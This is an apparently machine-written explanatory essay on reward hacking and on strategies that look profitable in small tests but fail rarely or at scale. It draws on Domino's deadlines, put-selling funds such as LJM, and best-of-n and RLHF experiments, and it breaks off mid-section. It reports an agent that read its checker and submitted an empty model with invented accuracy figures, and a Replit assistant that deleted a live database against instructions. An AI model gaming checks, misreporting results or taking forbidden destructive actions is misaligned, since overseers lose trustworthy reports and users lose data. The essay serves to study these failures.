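# AI agent behavior that pays off in testing and fails late or at scale

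## Why a flawed strategy can look profitable at first

An AI agent is a system that takes many steps toward a goal, using software tools or working inside an environment such as a company's code base or a simulated market. The people who build, buy or live with an agent can rarely measure the true objective, what they want from it, directly, so they measure a proxy, a substitute score such as tests passed, user approval or profit this quarter. Training pushes the agent toward whatever raises the proxy, and managers keep the versions that score best.

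Reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy in ways that do not serve the true objective. Overoptimization means pushing a proxy so far that performance on the true objective gets worse while the proxy score keeps rising, which researchers have observed in laboratory experiments. Some reward hacks fail the first time a person looks at the output. Others bring in real money or praise for months because the conditions under which they fail have not come up yet.

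### A delivery deadline as a proxy

In 1984, Domino's Pizza began promising that a pizza would arrive within 30 minutes or be free (later, $3 off). Its proxy was the share of pizzas that arrived on time. According to The Hustle's *The failure of the Domino's 30-minute delivery guarantee*, the chain put that share at 89% in 1984 and 95% in the late 1980s, sent mystery customers to time its stores, and used the results to decide pay, bonuses and promotions. Over the decade, its share of the US pizza business grew from very small to about 15%.

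Domino's stores met the deadline mostly by working efficiently. They sold two sizes of pizza, had no tables and claimed to cook an order in seven minutes. But a driver who left the store late could also make the deadline by speeding, and that delivery still counted as on time. In a company survey from 1984, 10% of drivers admitted to driving recklessly. Domino's confirmed that it knew of 20 people who died in 1988 in crashes involving its drivers. The chain grew past 2,000 restaurants in those years, so this was roughly one death per hundred restaurants, and nearly every manager saw a good on-time rate and no deaths.

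In 1993, a jury awarded nearly $79 million to a St. Louis woman whose car had been hit four years earlier by a Domino's driver who ran a red light. The company dropped its 30-minute guarantee within days. Its president, Thomas Monaghan, told the Los Angeles Times, in *Jury Award Ends Domino's 30-Minute Delivery Pledge*, that the verdict "put us over the edge", but insisted that Domino's was the safest delivery company in the world. He had some grounds for defending the company, since its franchise manual warned against speeding in capital letters, and any firm that sends thousands of young drivers out at night will have crashes. It is unclear how many of the 20 deaths the deadline caused. Domino's lost money on late pizzas the same evening, and those losses came to about $78 million in the year before the verdict, according to The Hustle. Crashes hurt other people first, and the company paid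 for them years later, through the courts.

Companies now score customer-service agents in much the same way, usually by containment, the share of inquiries that an AI system handles without passing the customer to a person. In CX Today's *Why AI Trained to Say "No" Is Failing Your Customers*, an executive at Five9, which sells contact-center software, explains the measure's appeal with a calculation: 100,000 contained inquiries a week at five euros each come to 26 million euros a year. But a customer who gives up trying to reach a human also counts as contained, as Angselius Schönbeck argues in *Your contact center AI is succeeding, but are your customers still suffering?* An agent that makes humans hard to reach would therefore raise its containment rate at once, while the customers it drives away would leave later and be counted in another department's figures.

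### What makes a proxy hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Write J for the average total reward that a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, earns over time. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) while J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Switching from one policy to another can raise the score while lowering the true value. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic alone (score 1, true value 1) to cleaning the other two rooms (score 0, true value 2). Rewarding both the attic and the bedroom is safe because the kitchen, the only room left out, is worth no more than either of them.

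Safe proxies of this kind are rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent can randomize its actions in any proportions, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks policies exactly as the true objective does, or when either the proxy or the objective scores all policies equally. The theorem concerns what could happen and doesn't show that training will find the bad policy. The definition of hackability also covers proxies nobody would have trusted. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore counts behavior as hacking only if the proxy was reasonable to begin with. An agent trained on a score unrelated to the goal will do badly, but few people would call that hacking. Managers relied on the on-time delivery rate because it was a reasonable proxy.

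A shortcut whose drawbacks aren't measured raises the score, so training reinforces it and managers promote the version that has it. An ordinary bug, by contrast, is an accident that lowers the score at least as often as it raises it, and when the score drops, somebody looks for the cause. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that scoring reduces many different behaviors to the same number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may earn equal marks, and optimization then drifts toward whichever is easier to produce. Reward hacking need not involve trickery. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, counts plain neglect of unmeasured quality as a form of it.

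In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) describes an agent given a five-step job that ended in a trained prediction model and a report on its accuracy. The agent read the program that would check its submission, worked out that the checker never opened the model file, and handed in an empty file with invented accuracy figures. It passed every automated check. The agent ran on DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an older model trained mainly by reinforcement learning, which rewards high-scoring behavior. That model exploited such gaps in 13.9% of runs, compared with 0.6% for a sibling with the same architecture and initial training but little of that emphasis on reward. The two models also differ in other parts of their later training, so the comparison suggests but does not establish that the emphasis on reward caused the difference. When Thaman closed the loopholes across the benchmark, exploits fell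 by about 88% and the agents completed as many tasks as before, which shows that they could do the work without the shortcuts.

### Three ways a failure stays hidden

A latent failure is a harm already built into a system's behavior that has not yet shown up in any measurement. The term comes from accident research. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide (or Bias) the Understanding and Analysis of Risks* summarizes James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which latent failures are weaknesses such as a poor management decision or a flawed design, and active failures are the errors and violations of frontline workers. On that reading, the guarantee at Domino's was the latent failure, and running the red light was the active one.

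A latent failure can stay hidden because its trigger is rare. A fund that sells insurance against market crashes collects steady premiums until a crash comes. This exposure to a rare loss large enough to outweigh many ordinary gains is called tail risk. A failure can also stay hidden because the harm accumulates slowly. A programmer who fixes every problem in the quickest way may ship on time all year and end up with a program that is too fragile to change safely. Other harm appears only when many people or agents use the same strategy. One driver who cuts through a side street saves five minutes, but the street jams when a navigation app sends everyone down it.

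The rare trigger is the easiest of these to put into numbers. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 on each task where nothing goes wrong, and loses 1,000 when it fails, which happens with probability 0.002, or once in 500 tasks. Its average result per task is

0.998 × 1 − 0.002 × 1,000 = −1.002.

Suppose a team tests the shortcut on 200 tasks. The chance that all 200 go well is 0.998²⁰⁰, or about 67%, so in about two tests out of three the team records a profit of 200 and no losses. If the team then uses the shortcut on 10,000 tasks, it can expect about 20 failures and a net loss of roughly 10,000. The shortcut stays profitable over those 10,000 tasks only if it fails nine times or fewer, which has about a 1 in 200 chance of happening.

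An honest method that earns 0.5 on every task and never fails would make 100 over 200 tasks. A manager who tries both methods on 200 tasks and keeps the one that scored higher will keep the shortcut two times out of three. Because a single loss would have put the shortcut's score below the honest method's, every manager who keeps it will have seen it finish all 200 tasks without a loss.

Two hundred tasks is not a small test by the field's standards. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured 15 models on two established sets of tasks, one of 165 and one that shrank to 26 after they removed faulty tasks. They ran each task five times and kept safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. Their examples from real use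 include a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database against instructions after its makers had judged it capable. The gap in scale between testing and use is even wider for chatbots. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

### The rule of three

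After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. Any higher failure rate would produce such a clean run less than one time in 20. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to use this statistical shortcut when reporting operations without complications, and applied it to published series of keyhole operations. None of the series had reported a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the data were still compatible with up to 4 such injuries in 1,000 operations, or up to 12 in 100.

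If the shortcut gains 1 when it works and loses 1,000 when it fails, it breaks even when 1 − p = 1,000p, which puts the failure rate p at 1 in 1,001. It takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to bring the upper bound on p below that rate. More generally, the number of failure-free trials needed is about three times the ratio of the loss to the gain, so a shortcut that risks a million to earn 1 needs about three million.

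| Tasks in the test | Chance that the shortcut shows no loss | Upper bound on the failure rate after a clean run | Average result over the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 6% | −50 |
| 200 | 67% | 1.5% | −200 |
| 1,000 | 14% | 0.3% | −1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.25% | 0.1% | −3,000 |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 0.03% | −10,000 |

Most existing tests are too small to rule out rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviews eight public suites of safety tests, which range from 250 to 2,100 prompts. Even a perfect result on the largest suite is compatible with a failure rate of 1 in 701. Such tests are still useful for detecting more frequent failures, since 299 clean trials are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100. But someone who initially thinks a shortcut is equally likely to be harmless or to fail once in 500 tasks should still put the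 chance of the flaw at 40% after 200 clean tasks.

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) accidentally demonstrates how small tests can miss rare failures. The experimenters made a tool fail at random at fixed rates, the lowest being 1 in 1,000, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 10,000, and capped each batch at 50 trials. None of the 90 batches at those three rates produced a failure. The experimenters had set the rates, so they recognized that the zeros came from small samples, but a company testing its own agent doesn't know the true failure rate.

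### Where the arithmetic stops working

All of this assumes that trials are independent and drawn from the same mix of situations as real use. Test writers often produce many variations on a few templates, and results within a template tend to be similar. By the standard correction that Kaur gives, 3,000 prompts built as 25 variations on each of 120 templates, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within a template, provide about as much information as 880 independent ones. Test prompts also differ from ordinary traffic. When Kaur compared two popular sets of hostile prompts with 9,089 real user queries, the test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real ones. They may still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended. But without some reason to think the test mix resembles the mix in real use, a test with no failures doesn't set an upper limit on the failure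 rate in use.

More and better-chosen trials can fix those defects, but they don't help detect harm that accumulates. Suppose that each use of a different shortcut earns $1 but adds $0.01 to the cost of every later task. The total is a profit of about $50 after 100 tasks, zero after 201, and a loss of about $4,000 after 1,000. A tester who starts every trial from a fresh copy of the system will record a gain of exactly $1 each time, however many trials the test has.

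Adoption also breaks the assumptions, because the failure rate then depends on how many others use the strategy, and a test of one agent measures the rate only when one agent uses it. A related problem is correlated failure, in which many copies or users of a system fail at the same time for the same reason. Suppose 10,000 copies of the original shortcut each do one task a day. If they fail independently, about 20 fail on the first day and the owner sees the loss that evening. If they all fail on the same trigger, which occurs on 1 day in 500, the average loss per task is the same, but the owner collects 10,000 a day until the trigger occurs and then loses 10 million at once. There is about a 50% chance that the trigger takes more than 346 days to occur.

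## A fund that sells insurance against market crashes

Selling a put option is much like taking the shortcut that earns a little on most tasks and loses heavily on a rare one. The buyer pays the seller a premium for the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, the strike price, until a set date. If the asset stays above the strike price, the option expires worthless and the seller keeps the premium. If it falls below, the seller has to make up the difference.

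The economist James Hamilton gave an example on his blog, Econbrowser, when the S&P 500 index of large US companies stood at about 1,250. For roughly $750, an investor could buy a put that paid $100 for every point the index was below 1,150 on a date in March 2006. Traders call a put like this "out of the money" because the index has to drop some way before the put pays anything. A pension fund that owns shares might buy such puts for the same reason a homeowner buys fire insurance. The seller keeps the $750 if the index falls by less than 8%, but owes $15,000, or 20 times the premium, if it falls by a fifth to 1,000.

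### Eight winning years

In 2001, Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, published the track record of an imaginary hedge fund called Capital Decimation Partners. (A hedge fund is a lightly regulated investment pool whose managers usually keep their methods secret.) He calculated its returns by applying one simple strategy to actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999. In *The Dynamics of the Hedge Fund Industry*, Lo (2005) shows the results before revealing the strategy.

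| | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Standard deviation of monthly returns | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Losing months out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Final value of $1 | about $27.20 | about $3.70 |

The fund only sold puts on the S&P 500, a strategy that requires no knowledge of companies or the economy. Each month it sold as many options as its collateral allowed, with up to three months to run and strike prices about 7% below the index. Its first trade, in December 1991, was 2,300 puts with a strike price of 360 when the index stood at 387. They brought in about $1.06 million on capital of $10 million and expired worthless in March.

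In Econbrowser's account, the fund grew from $100 million to $2.7 billion, or 41% a year. The starting sum was actually $10 million, which doesn't affect the multiple. The 41% assumes continuous compounding, as Hamilton confirmed when a reader questioned it. With yearly compounding, 27-fold growth over eight years is 51% a year, against about 18% for the index. The same reader found a bookkeeping error in the list of trades for 1992. Lo's table shows a profit of $1.87 million on the first batch of 2,300 puts, which is more than the premium, the most an option seller can earn. Correcting the entry would lower the final multiple from 27 to about 26.

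The worst stretch was August and September 1998, around the time the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly failed. Capital Decimation Partners lost 18.3% and then 16.2%, almost a third of its value in two months, while the index lost 14%. But October and November were the fund's two best months, with gains of 27.0% and 22.8%, and by the end of November it was worth more than at the start of August. It gained 87.3% for the year. The fund also lost 10.7% in October 1999. An investor who saw only the annual figures would have seen eight gains in a row, the smallest 22.1%.

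The calculation somewhat understates the fund's risk because it revalues the options only once a month. A real broker checks collateral every day and might have closed the fund in September 1998, before the recovery. The fund also benefited from trading in the 1990s, which had no crash like the one in October 1987, when the S&P 500 fell by about 20% in a single day. If the same fall had happened just after the fund's first trade, the fund would have owed about $11.6 million on those 2,300 puts and had about $11.1 million to pay with.

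### How a high Sharpe ratio can conceal a crash

The Sharpe ratio in the table is one of the most common measures of investment performance. William Sharpe devised it in 1966 to evaluate mutual funds. It divides a fund's average return, after subtracting the interest on a safe investment, by the standard deviation of its returns, which measures how far they typically stray from their average:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − safe interest rate) / standard deviation.

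After subtracting safe interest of about 0.4% a month, the S&P 500 in the table has a monthly excess return of 1.0%. Dividing that by its standard deviation of 3.6%, then multiplying by the square root of 12 to turn the monthly ratio into an annual one, gives a little under 1. A fund that borrows to double its bets doubles both its excess return and its standard deviation, so its ratio stays the same. This makes the ratio useful for comparing a cautious fund with a bold one.

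An unusually good year can lower a fund's Sharpe ratio, because it raises the standard deviation just as a bad year does. In *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) imagined analysts who always know which half of the companies in an industry will do better over the next year. A fund that bets on the better half against the worse half can't lose, and on US data from 1981 to 1999 it would typically have made about 64% a year. But a fund with such an analyst in every industry would have had a Sharpe ratio of only 4.26, because some of its winning years were much better than others. If it could have thrown away all profit above that of its worst year, its returns would have been constant and its ratio infinite.

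Real managers can't discard profits after the fact, but they can sell their best outcomes in advance by selling call options, which entitle the buyer to any rise above a strike price. They can also sell puts. Goetzmann and colleagues worked out which combination gives the highest attainable Sharpe ratio to a manager with no forecasting ability. Let p be the true probability of some market outcome, and let q be the probability implied by option prices, meaning what investors pay for a contract worth $1 in that outcome, adjusted for interest. If the portfolio's average excess return is m and the highest attainable Sharpe ratio is S, its excess return in each outcome is

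x = m + (m / S²)(1 − q/p).

The ratio q/p is the price of insurance against an outcome relative to its true odds. In a boom, people have little need for extra money, so q/p is low. Because q/p can't go below zero, x can't exceed m + m/S². People will pay far more than the odds justify for protection against a crash, and in standard models of the market q/p has no upper limit. The portfolio's returns therefore have a cut-off right tail and a fat left tail, with modest gains in most years and an occasional disastrous loss.

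The table below applies the formula to an example from the paper. In the example, the index returns an average of 16% a year with a volatility of 15%, the safe interest rate is 5%, and the portfolio has the same average return as the index.

| Index over one year | Portfolio with the best Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| +50% | +31% |
| +20% | +23% |
| +10% | +17% |
| 0% | +7% |
| −10% | −11% |
| −20% | −43% |
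| −30% | −107% |

A loss of 107% means the investors lose everything and the fund still owes money. In this model, the index falls by 20% or more on average less than once a century, so a manager could easily retire before it happened. Falls that large are more common in real markets. The manager doesn't need exotic contracts either. For each unit of the index, selling 2.58 puts with a strike price 12% below the starting level and 0.77 calls with a strike price 12% above it raises the Sharpe ratio from 0.631 to 0.743, close to the maximum of 0.748.

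These are long-run averages that include crashes, and they aren't dramatic. Even when the index has a ratio of 1.00, about the S&P 500's ratio in the 1990s, the best possible portfolio in the simplest version of the model reaches only 1.31. Capital Decimation Partners scored 1.94, either because buyers of puts paid more than the model assumes or because the fund went eight years without a severe crash, and probably both. A short record can make a strategy like this look far better than the theoretical maximum suggests.

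Investors who move money to the funds with the best ratios will tend to select for this exposure, much as training selects for whatever raises an agent's score. Lo notes that institutions that budget by standard deviation would give such a fund an especially large allocation because its returns look steady. Goetzmann and colleagues mention a Dallas firm, Integral Investment Management, whose manager boasted of the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry in 1998. He seems to have achieved it partly by selling out-of-the-money puts. He reportedly told officials of the Art Institute of Chicago, which went on to lose nearly $43 million, that the fund could lose money only if the stocks behind its options dropped more than 30%.

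A better formula helps with part of the problem. *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures* (2007), the successor to the paper on Sharpe ratios, showed that under certain conditions there is a measure whose score a manager can't raise without real information. It resembles an average of how much a cautious investor would value each return in the record, so one very large loss outweighs many small gains. A manager who sells crash insurance at a fair price can't expect to raise this score over time. But the measure still relies on past returns, so it can't penalize the risk of a crash when the record doesn't contain one.

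### Imitating a skilled manager

*The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) asks what investors can learn about a fund manager from a good record. In its example, a man named Oz with no investment skill opens a fund with $100 million. He finds an event with a 10% chance of happening within the year, such as an exceptionally large rise in the stock market, and sells 111 contracts that each pay $1 million if it does. The contracts sell for $100,000 each and bring in about $11 million, and he puts the resulting $111 million into Treasury bills at 4% interest. He has a 90% chance of owing nothing on the contracts and reporting a 15.5% return. If the event happens, he pays out $111 million and leaves his investors with about $4.5 million.

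Oz charges "two and twenty", the usual hedge fund fee of 2% of the money under management plus 20% of the profit above a benchmark. Over five years, he can expect to collect more than $19 million. The fund has a 59% chance of never crashing in that time, in which case nobody finds out. Until it crashes, it earns the same return every year, so its standard deviation is zero and its measured Sharpe ratio is infinite, although its true Sharpe ratio, with the crashes counted, is practically zero.

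The trick works for any target. Suppose that an unskilled manager with $100 wants to look like someone who beats the benchmark by 10% a year. He sells 110 contracts that each pay $1 if an event with a probability of 1/11 occurs. At a fair price, they bring in $10, and he now holds the $110 that he needs to cover them. With probability 10/11, or 1/1.1, the event doesn't occur and he keeps the $110. Otherwise he loses everything. The average result is still $100, so this is a fair bet and nobody has overpaid. Repeating it every year, he survives for five years with probability (1/1.1)⁵, or 62%. Foster and Young give the odds for other targets:

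| Extra return each year | Survives 5 years | Survives 10 years | Survives 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

More frequent reports wouldn't help investors spot the manager. If he had to publish his returns every day, they would have more than 1,800 daily results after five years instead of five annual ones. But he could make a much smaller bet each day, and his chance of lasting five years would still be 62%. In the test of 200 tasks, every extra task was another chance for the shortcut to fail. Here the manager chooses the failure rate and can lower it to suit the number of tests.

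A long record of high returns is some evidence of skill, because no fair bet can multiply a fund by M with a probability above 1/M. Suppose that one manager in ten can reliably beat the benchmark by 10% a year, and that the other nine imitate that manager. After five years of beating the benchmark by that much, the chance that a surviving manager is skilled has risen from 10% to 15%. After 20 years, it is 43%. Most investors can't wait that long. Skill can be even harder to judge because, as Lo notes, most hedge fund databases leave out funds that failed and closed, so an imitator who crashes may disappear from the record.

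Some imitators may not realize that they lack skill. Foster and Young observe that the usual fees make the same risky strategies attractive to a con artist, who knows he can't beat the market, and to an unskilled manager who sincerely thinks he can. Ordinary-looking strategies can also carry the same kind of risk as selling a put. Goetzmann and colleagues cite research on merger arbitrage, in which a fund buys shares of companies that are about to be taken over. Its returns resemble those from selling options, since most deals go through at a small profit and a few collapse.

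### Why deferred pay and clawbacks fall short

Delaying managers' pay screens out some imitators, particularly those who aim for very high returns, but the rest can still expect to be paid for skill they don't have. Foster and Young consider a contract that pays nothing for ten years and then gives the manager 20% of whatever the fund has earned above its benchmark. If the benchmark doubles over the decade, an imitator who fakes an extra 3% a year has a 74% chance of collecting 13.8% of the fund's original size, or $13.8 million on a $100 million fund. If the fund crashes, he gets nothing, but he loses only the little he spent setting up the scheme.

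A clawback, which makes managers return past bonuses after later losses, has much the same effect. It can't push a manager's total pay below zero, so the manager still can't lose money on the bet. *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), the journal version of the two economists' work, concluded that neither postponed bonuses nor clawbacks will stop the gaming unless investors can also see a manager's positions and strategies. The two economists also proved that no pay contract based on returns alone can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones.

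Requiring managers to invest in their own funds would do little to deter the imitator. His bets are fair, so on average he loses nothing on his own stake, and he still collects fees on everyone else's. He could also buy options elsewhere to cancel out his share of the risk.

Penalties come closest to working, but a penalty large enough to keep out every imitator also keeps out every skilled manager. Suppose a manager has to deposit $10 million, which she forfeits if the fund crashes. A skilled manager who can beat the benchmark by 10% a year for five years could have earned an extra $6.1 million by investing the deposit herself, so she will take the job only if the fee is higher than that. An imitator has a 62% chance of earning the fee and a 38% chance of losing the $10 million, so he also breaks even at a fee of $6.1 million. The two break-even fees are equal for any deposit and any target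 return.

That result assumes that imitators care only about their average winnings. Most people would hesitate at a 38% chance of losing $10 million, so real penalties probably deter more imitators than the theorem implies. The proof also assumes that the manager can sell any contract at a fair price and at no cost. On the other hand, analyzing a single fund's contract leaves out the rewards of reputation. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, a later article on the same problem, finds that when managers and investors sign only short-term contracts, the temptation to take hidden risks is greater if a good record strongly affects investors' beliefs and the strategy can absorb a lot of new money.

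If returns aren't enough, investors could ask to see what the fund owns. That would have exposed Capital Decimation Partners at once, since it traded only puts. It might not have exposed a second imaginary fund, in which Lo reproduced the same risk by trading 500 ordinary stocks and no options. For one stock, then at $40, the fund bought more shares as the price fell and sold them as it rose, in amounts calculated to copy the gains and losses from selling a two-year put with a strike price of $25. An investor who read the weekly positions would probably take them for a bargain hunter's trades. Foster and Young's condition therefore has to include the rule behind the trades, and somebody has to calculate how that rule would perform in a crash.

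### The collapse of LJM

LJM, a Chicago investment firm, made those calculations every trading day. It sold options on S&P 500 futures (contracts whose value follows the index), most of them out-of-the-money puts. From 2013 it also offered the strategy to ordinary investors through a mutual fund, LJM Preservation and Growth, which aimed to earn 8% to 12% a year and bought some options as a partial hedge. The firm's private funds aimed for higher returns and hedged less. The money in these funds grew from about $450 million in February 2016 to about $1.3 billion two years later, according to the *Complaint* (2021) in a lawsuit by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

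Investors kept asking how much they could lose. In an April 2016 email, LJM's owner, Anthony Caine, wrote that the straight answers to their questions were ugly, and added, "Hell I would run." LJM told investors that the worst single-day loss to expect was about 20% for the mutual fund and 30% to 35% for the more aggressive versions, and said it had based these estimates on events such as the failure of Lehman Brothers in 2008. The SEC alleges that the firm's chief risk officer had actually taken the mutual fund's worst day so far, a loss of about 9%, doubled it and rounded up. LJM also tested the portfolio each day against 11 historical shocks. Those tests nearly always showed possible losses above the figures it gave investors, and many times showed losses close to or above 100%.

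In 2017, investors expected few large market swings and paid little for protection, so LJM could meet its targets only by taking more risk. From October it sold more puts, chose strike prices closer to the index and reduced its hedges relative to the options it sold. In an internal report, LJM estimated what the mutual fund would lose if the S&P 500 fell 5% and expected volatility rose by half. The estimated loss averaged 17.6% from January 2016 to September 2017 and had risen to 61.4% by January 31, 2018. In its newsletters during those months, LJM assured clients that risk levels were consistent.

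In January, the chief risk officer recommended closing some positions, which would have meant recording losses that the firm was unlikely to recover before the quarter ended. The SEC says Caine refused because he wanted a chance of showing a positive return for the quarter. On February 2 and 5, the S&P 500 fell a little over 6% in total, and the VIX, an index of the volatility implied by option prices, rose 177%. The broker then ordered LJM to sell everything. LJM's funds had lost more than $1 billion, or about 80% of their value.

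Capital Decimation Partners, the imaginary fund, lost less than a third of its value when the market fell 14% in 1998. LJM had sold so many options, at strike prices so close to the market, that a much smaller fall of 6% over a Friday and the following Monday was enough to ruin it. Its managers had also convinced themselves that volatility always returns to normal. The US futures regulator's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (CFTC, 2021) quotes the chief portfolio manager's testimony that "Time will solve the problem." The imaginary fund's rebound in the autumn of 1998 fits that belief, but a fund that has borrowed against its positions may have to sell them before a rebound comes.

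The firm's owner and managers did well in the meantime. Advisory fees at the company that ran the mutual fund grew by 400% from 2015 to 2017, and the chief portfolio manager received bonuses of more than $3 million over 2016 and 2017. Caine took out more than $15 million in 2017 and 2018, over $5 million of it after the collapse. The SEC (2025) announced that the defendants settled in June 2025 without admitting or denying the allegations. The judgments ordered them to pay about $6 million in all, including interest and penalties, which was well under 1% of what the investors had lost. The judgments also barred Caine from managing other people's investments for three years and the chief portfolio manager for one.

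### When selling crash insurance is a sound business

Selling puts is not wrong in itself, and neither regulator claims it is. Their charges against LJM concern what it told investors about its risks. Pension funds and other shareholders want protection against crashes, and they can only buy it if somebody sells it. Few people like losing money when everyone else does, so buyers will often pay more for protection than it pays out on average. LJM called the difference the "volatility premium" in its brochures. Econbrowser also accepts that some strategies of this kind may beat the market in the long run, as payment for greater risk.

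Whether the premium is high enough depends on the odds of a payout. If the $750 put pays either $15,000 or nothing, the seller breaks even on average when the chance of a payout is 1 in 20. A seller who underestimates that chance and charges too little for this insurance will slowly go bankrupt.

A fire insurer covers thousands of separate houses, which rarely burn down together, so it can learn the odds from them and spread the risk across them. Someone who sells puts on the S&P 500 can't do either by adding customers, because every put pays out in the same crash, so the seller has to keep enough capital to survive it. Lo's fund put up as little capital as its broker would accept and sold more puts whenever its capital grew, so it never built up a reserve.

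The fund's buyer also has to know what the risk is, and LJM shows that a general warning can do little to convey it. Its prospectus said that losses from selling puts could be large, as the CFTC acknowledges, but when clients asked how large, they were told 20%. At 10% a year, the middle of the mutual fund's target range, recovering from an 80% loss takes about 17 years, and the fund had been open for five.

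## Laboratory experiments in which the score rises and quality falls

LJM's investors found out how much risk they were carrying only when the market fell. In a laboratory, researchers can optimize the proxy as far as they like and measure both it and the true objective to see where they diverge. Most of these experiments use language models that write a single answer. An agent's task is more complex, but developers train agents with many of the same methods.

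### Scoring answers with a second model

People can say which of two answers is better more easily than they can define a good answer. Developers therefore ask people to compare many pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict their choices. Given a question and an answer, the reward model outputs a number, so a computer can score millions of answers without anyone reading them.

Developers use the scores in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they adjust the language model so that it gives high-scoring answers more often. In best-of-n sampling, they have the unchanged model write n answers to the same question and keep the one with the highest score. A larger n selects more strongly for high scores.

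A reward model is most reliable on answers that resemble the ones people compared. RLHF therefore usually includes a KL penalty, a charge for drifting from the original model. Training maximizes

average score − λ × KL,

where λ is the price of drifting and KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. To calculate KL, divide the new probability of each answer by its original probability, take the logarithm, and average over the answers the new model gives. If nothing has changed, KL is zero. If the original model gave some answer half the time and the new model always gives it, KL is log 2, or about 0.69. Best-of-n sampling causes drift too, of about log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to 0.64 for n = 4 and 3.6 for n = 100.

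### A good proxy that selects a bad answer

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example small enough to work by hand. A language model has three possible answers to a question. The proxy score is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone. The worst answer has a lot of this feature.

| Answer | Probability | True quality | Proxy score |
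|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

On the model's ordinary output, this is a good proxy. Its correlation with true quality is 0.88, and it correctly ranks two different answers drawn at random 92% of the time. It goes wrong only when the bad answer comes up, which is rare.

Now let the proxy choose the best of n answers. The bad answer wins whenever it appears at all, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The mediocre answer wins only if all n answers are mediocre, which has probability 0.49ⁿ. Otherwise the good answer wins. The average true quality is therefore

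0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ.

| n | Average proxy score | Average true quality | Share of bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.587 | 0.808 | 4% |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.624 | 0.808 | 18% |
| 19 | 0.626 | 0.741 | 32% |
| 100 | 0.637 | 0.466 | 87% |

Quality rises at first because selection quickly eliminates the mediocre answer. By n = 4 that gain is nearly complete, while the bad answer is still uncommon. After that, increasing n mainly gives the bad answer more chances to appear. From n = 19 onward, the selected answers are worse on average than unselected ones.

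The method would pass a light test. A team that tried n = 2 and then n = 4 would see both the score and the quality improve, and might reasonably spend more on computing to raise n to 100. If the team tried n = 4 on ten questions like this one, it would have a 45% chance of never seeing the bad answer. Watching the proxy score wouldn't help either, because it keeps rising as n increases.

Gans uses the example to study RLHF, where the same thing happens as the KL penalty gets weaker. The best policy under a penalty of weight λ multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. With λ = 0.035, average true quality is 0.86, slightly better than any choice of n achieves. With λ = 0.005 it is 0.55, and as λ approaches zero it falls to 0.4, because the model then gives only the bad answer. A KL penalty can therefore work well with the right λ, but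 nobody can find that λ by looking at the proxy.

### The "gold" reward model of 2022

The classic experiment is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI. To trace the whole curve for real language models, they needed a trustworthy quality rating at every stage of optimization. Paying people for that many ratings was too expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth.

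The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models from the GPT-3 family against each proxy. As optimization continued, the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then declined.

They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of KL, and found that two simple formulas fit the gold score:

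best-of-n: d(α − β d)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

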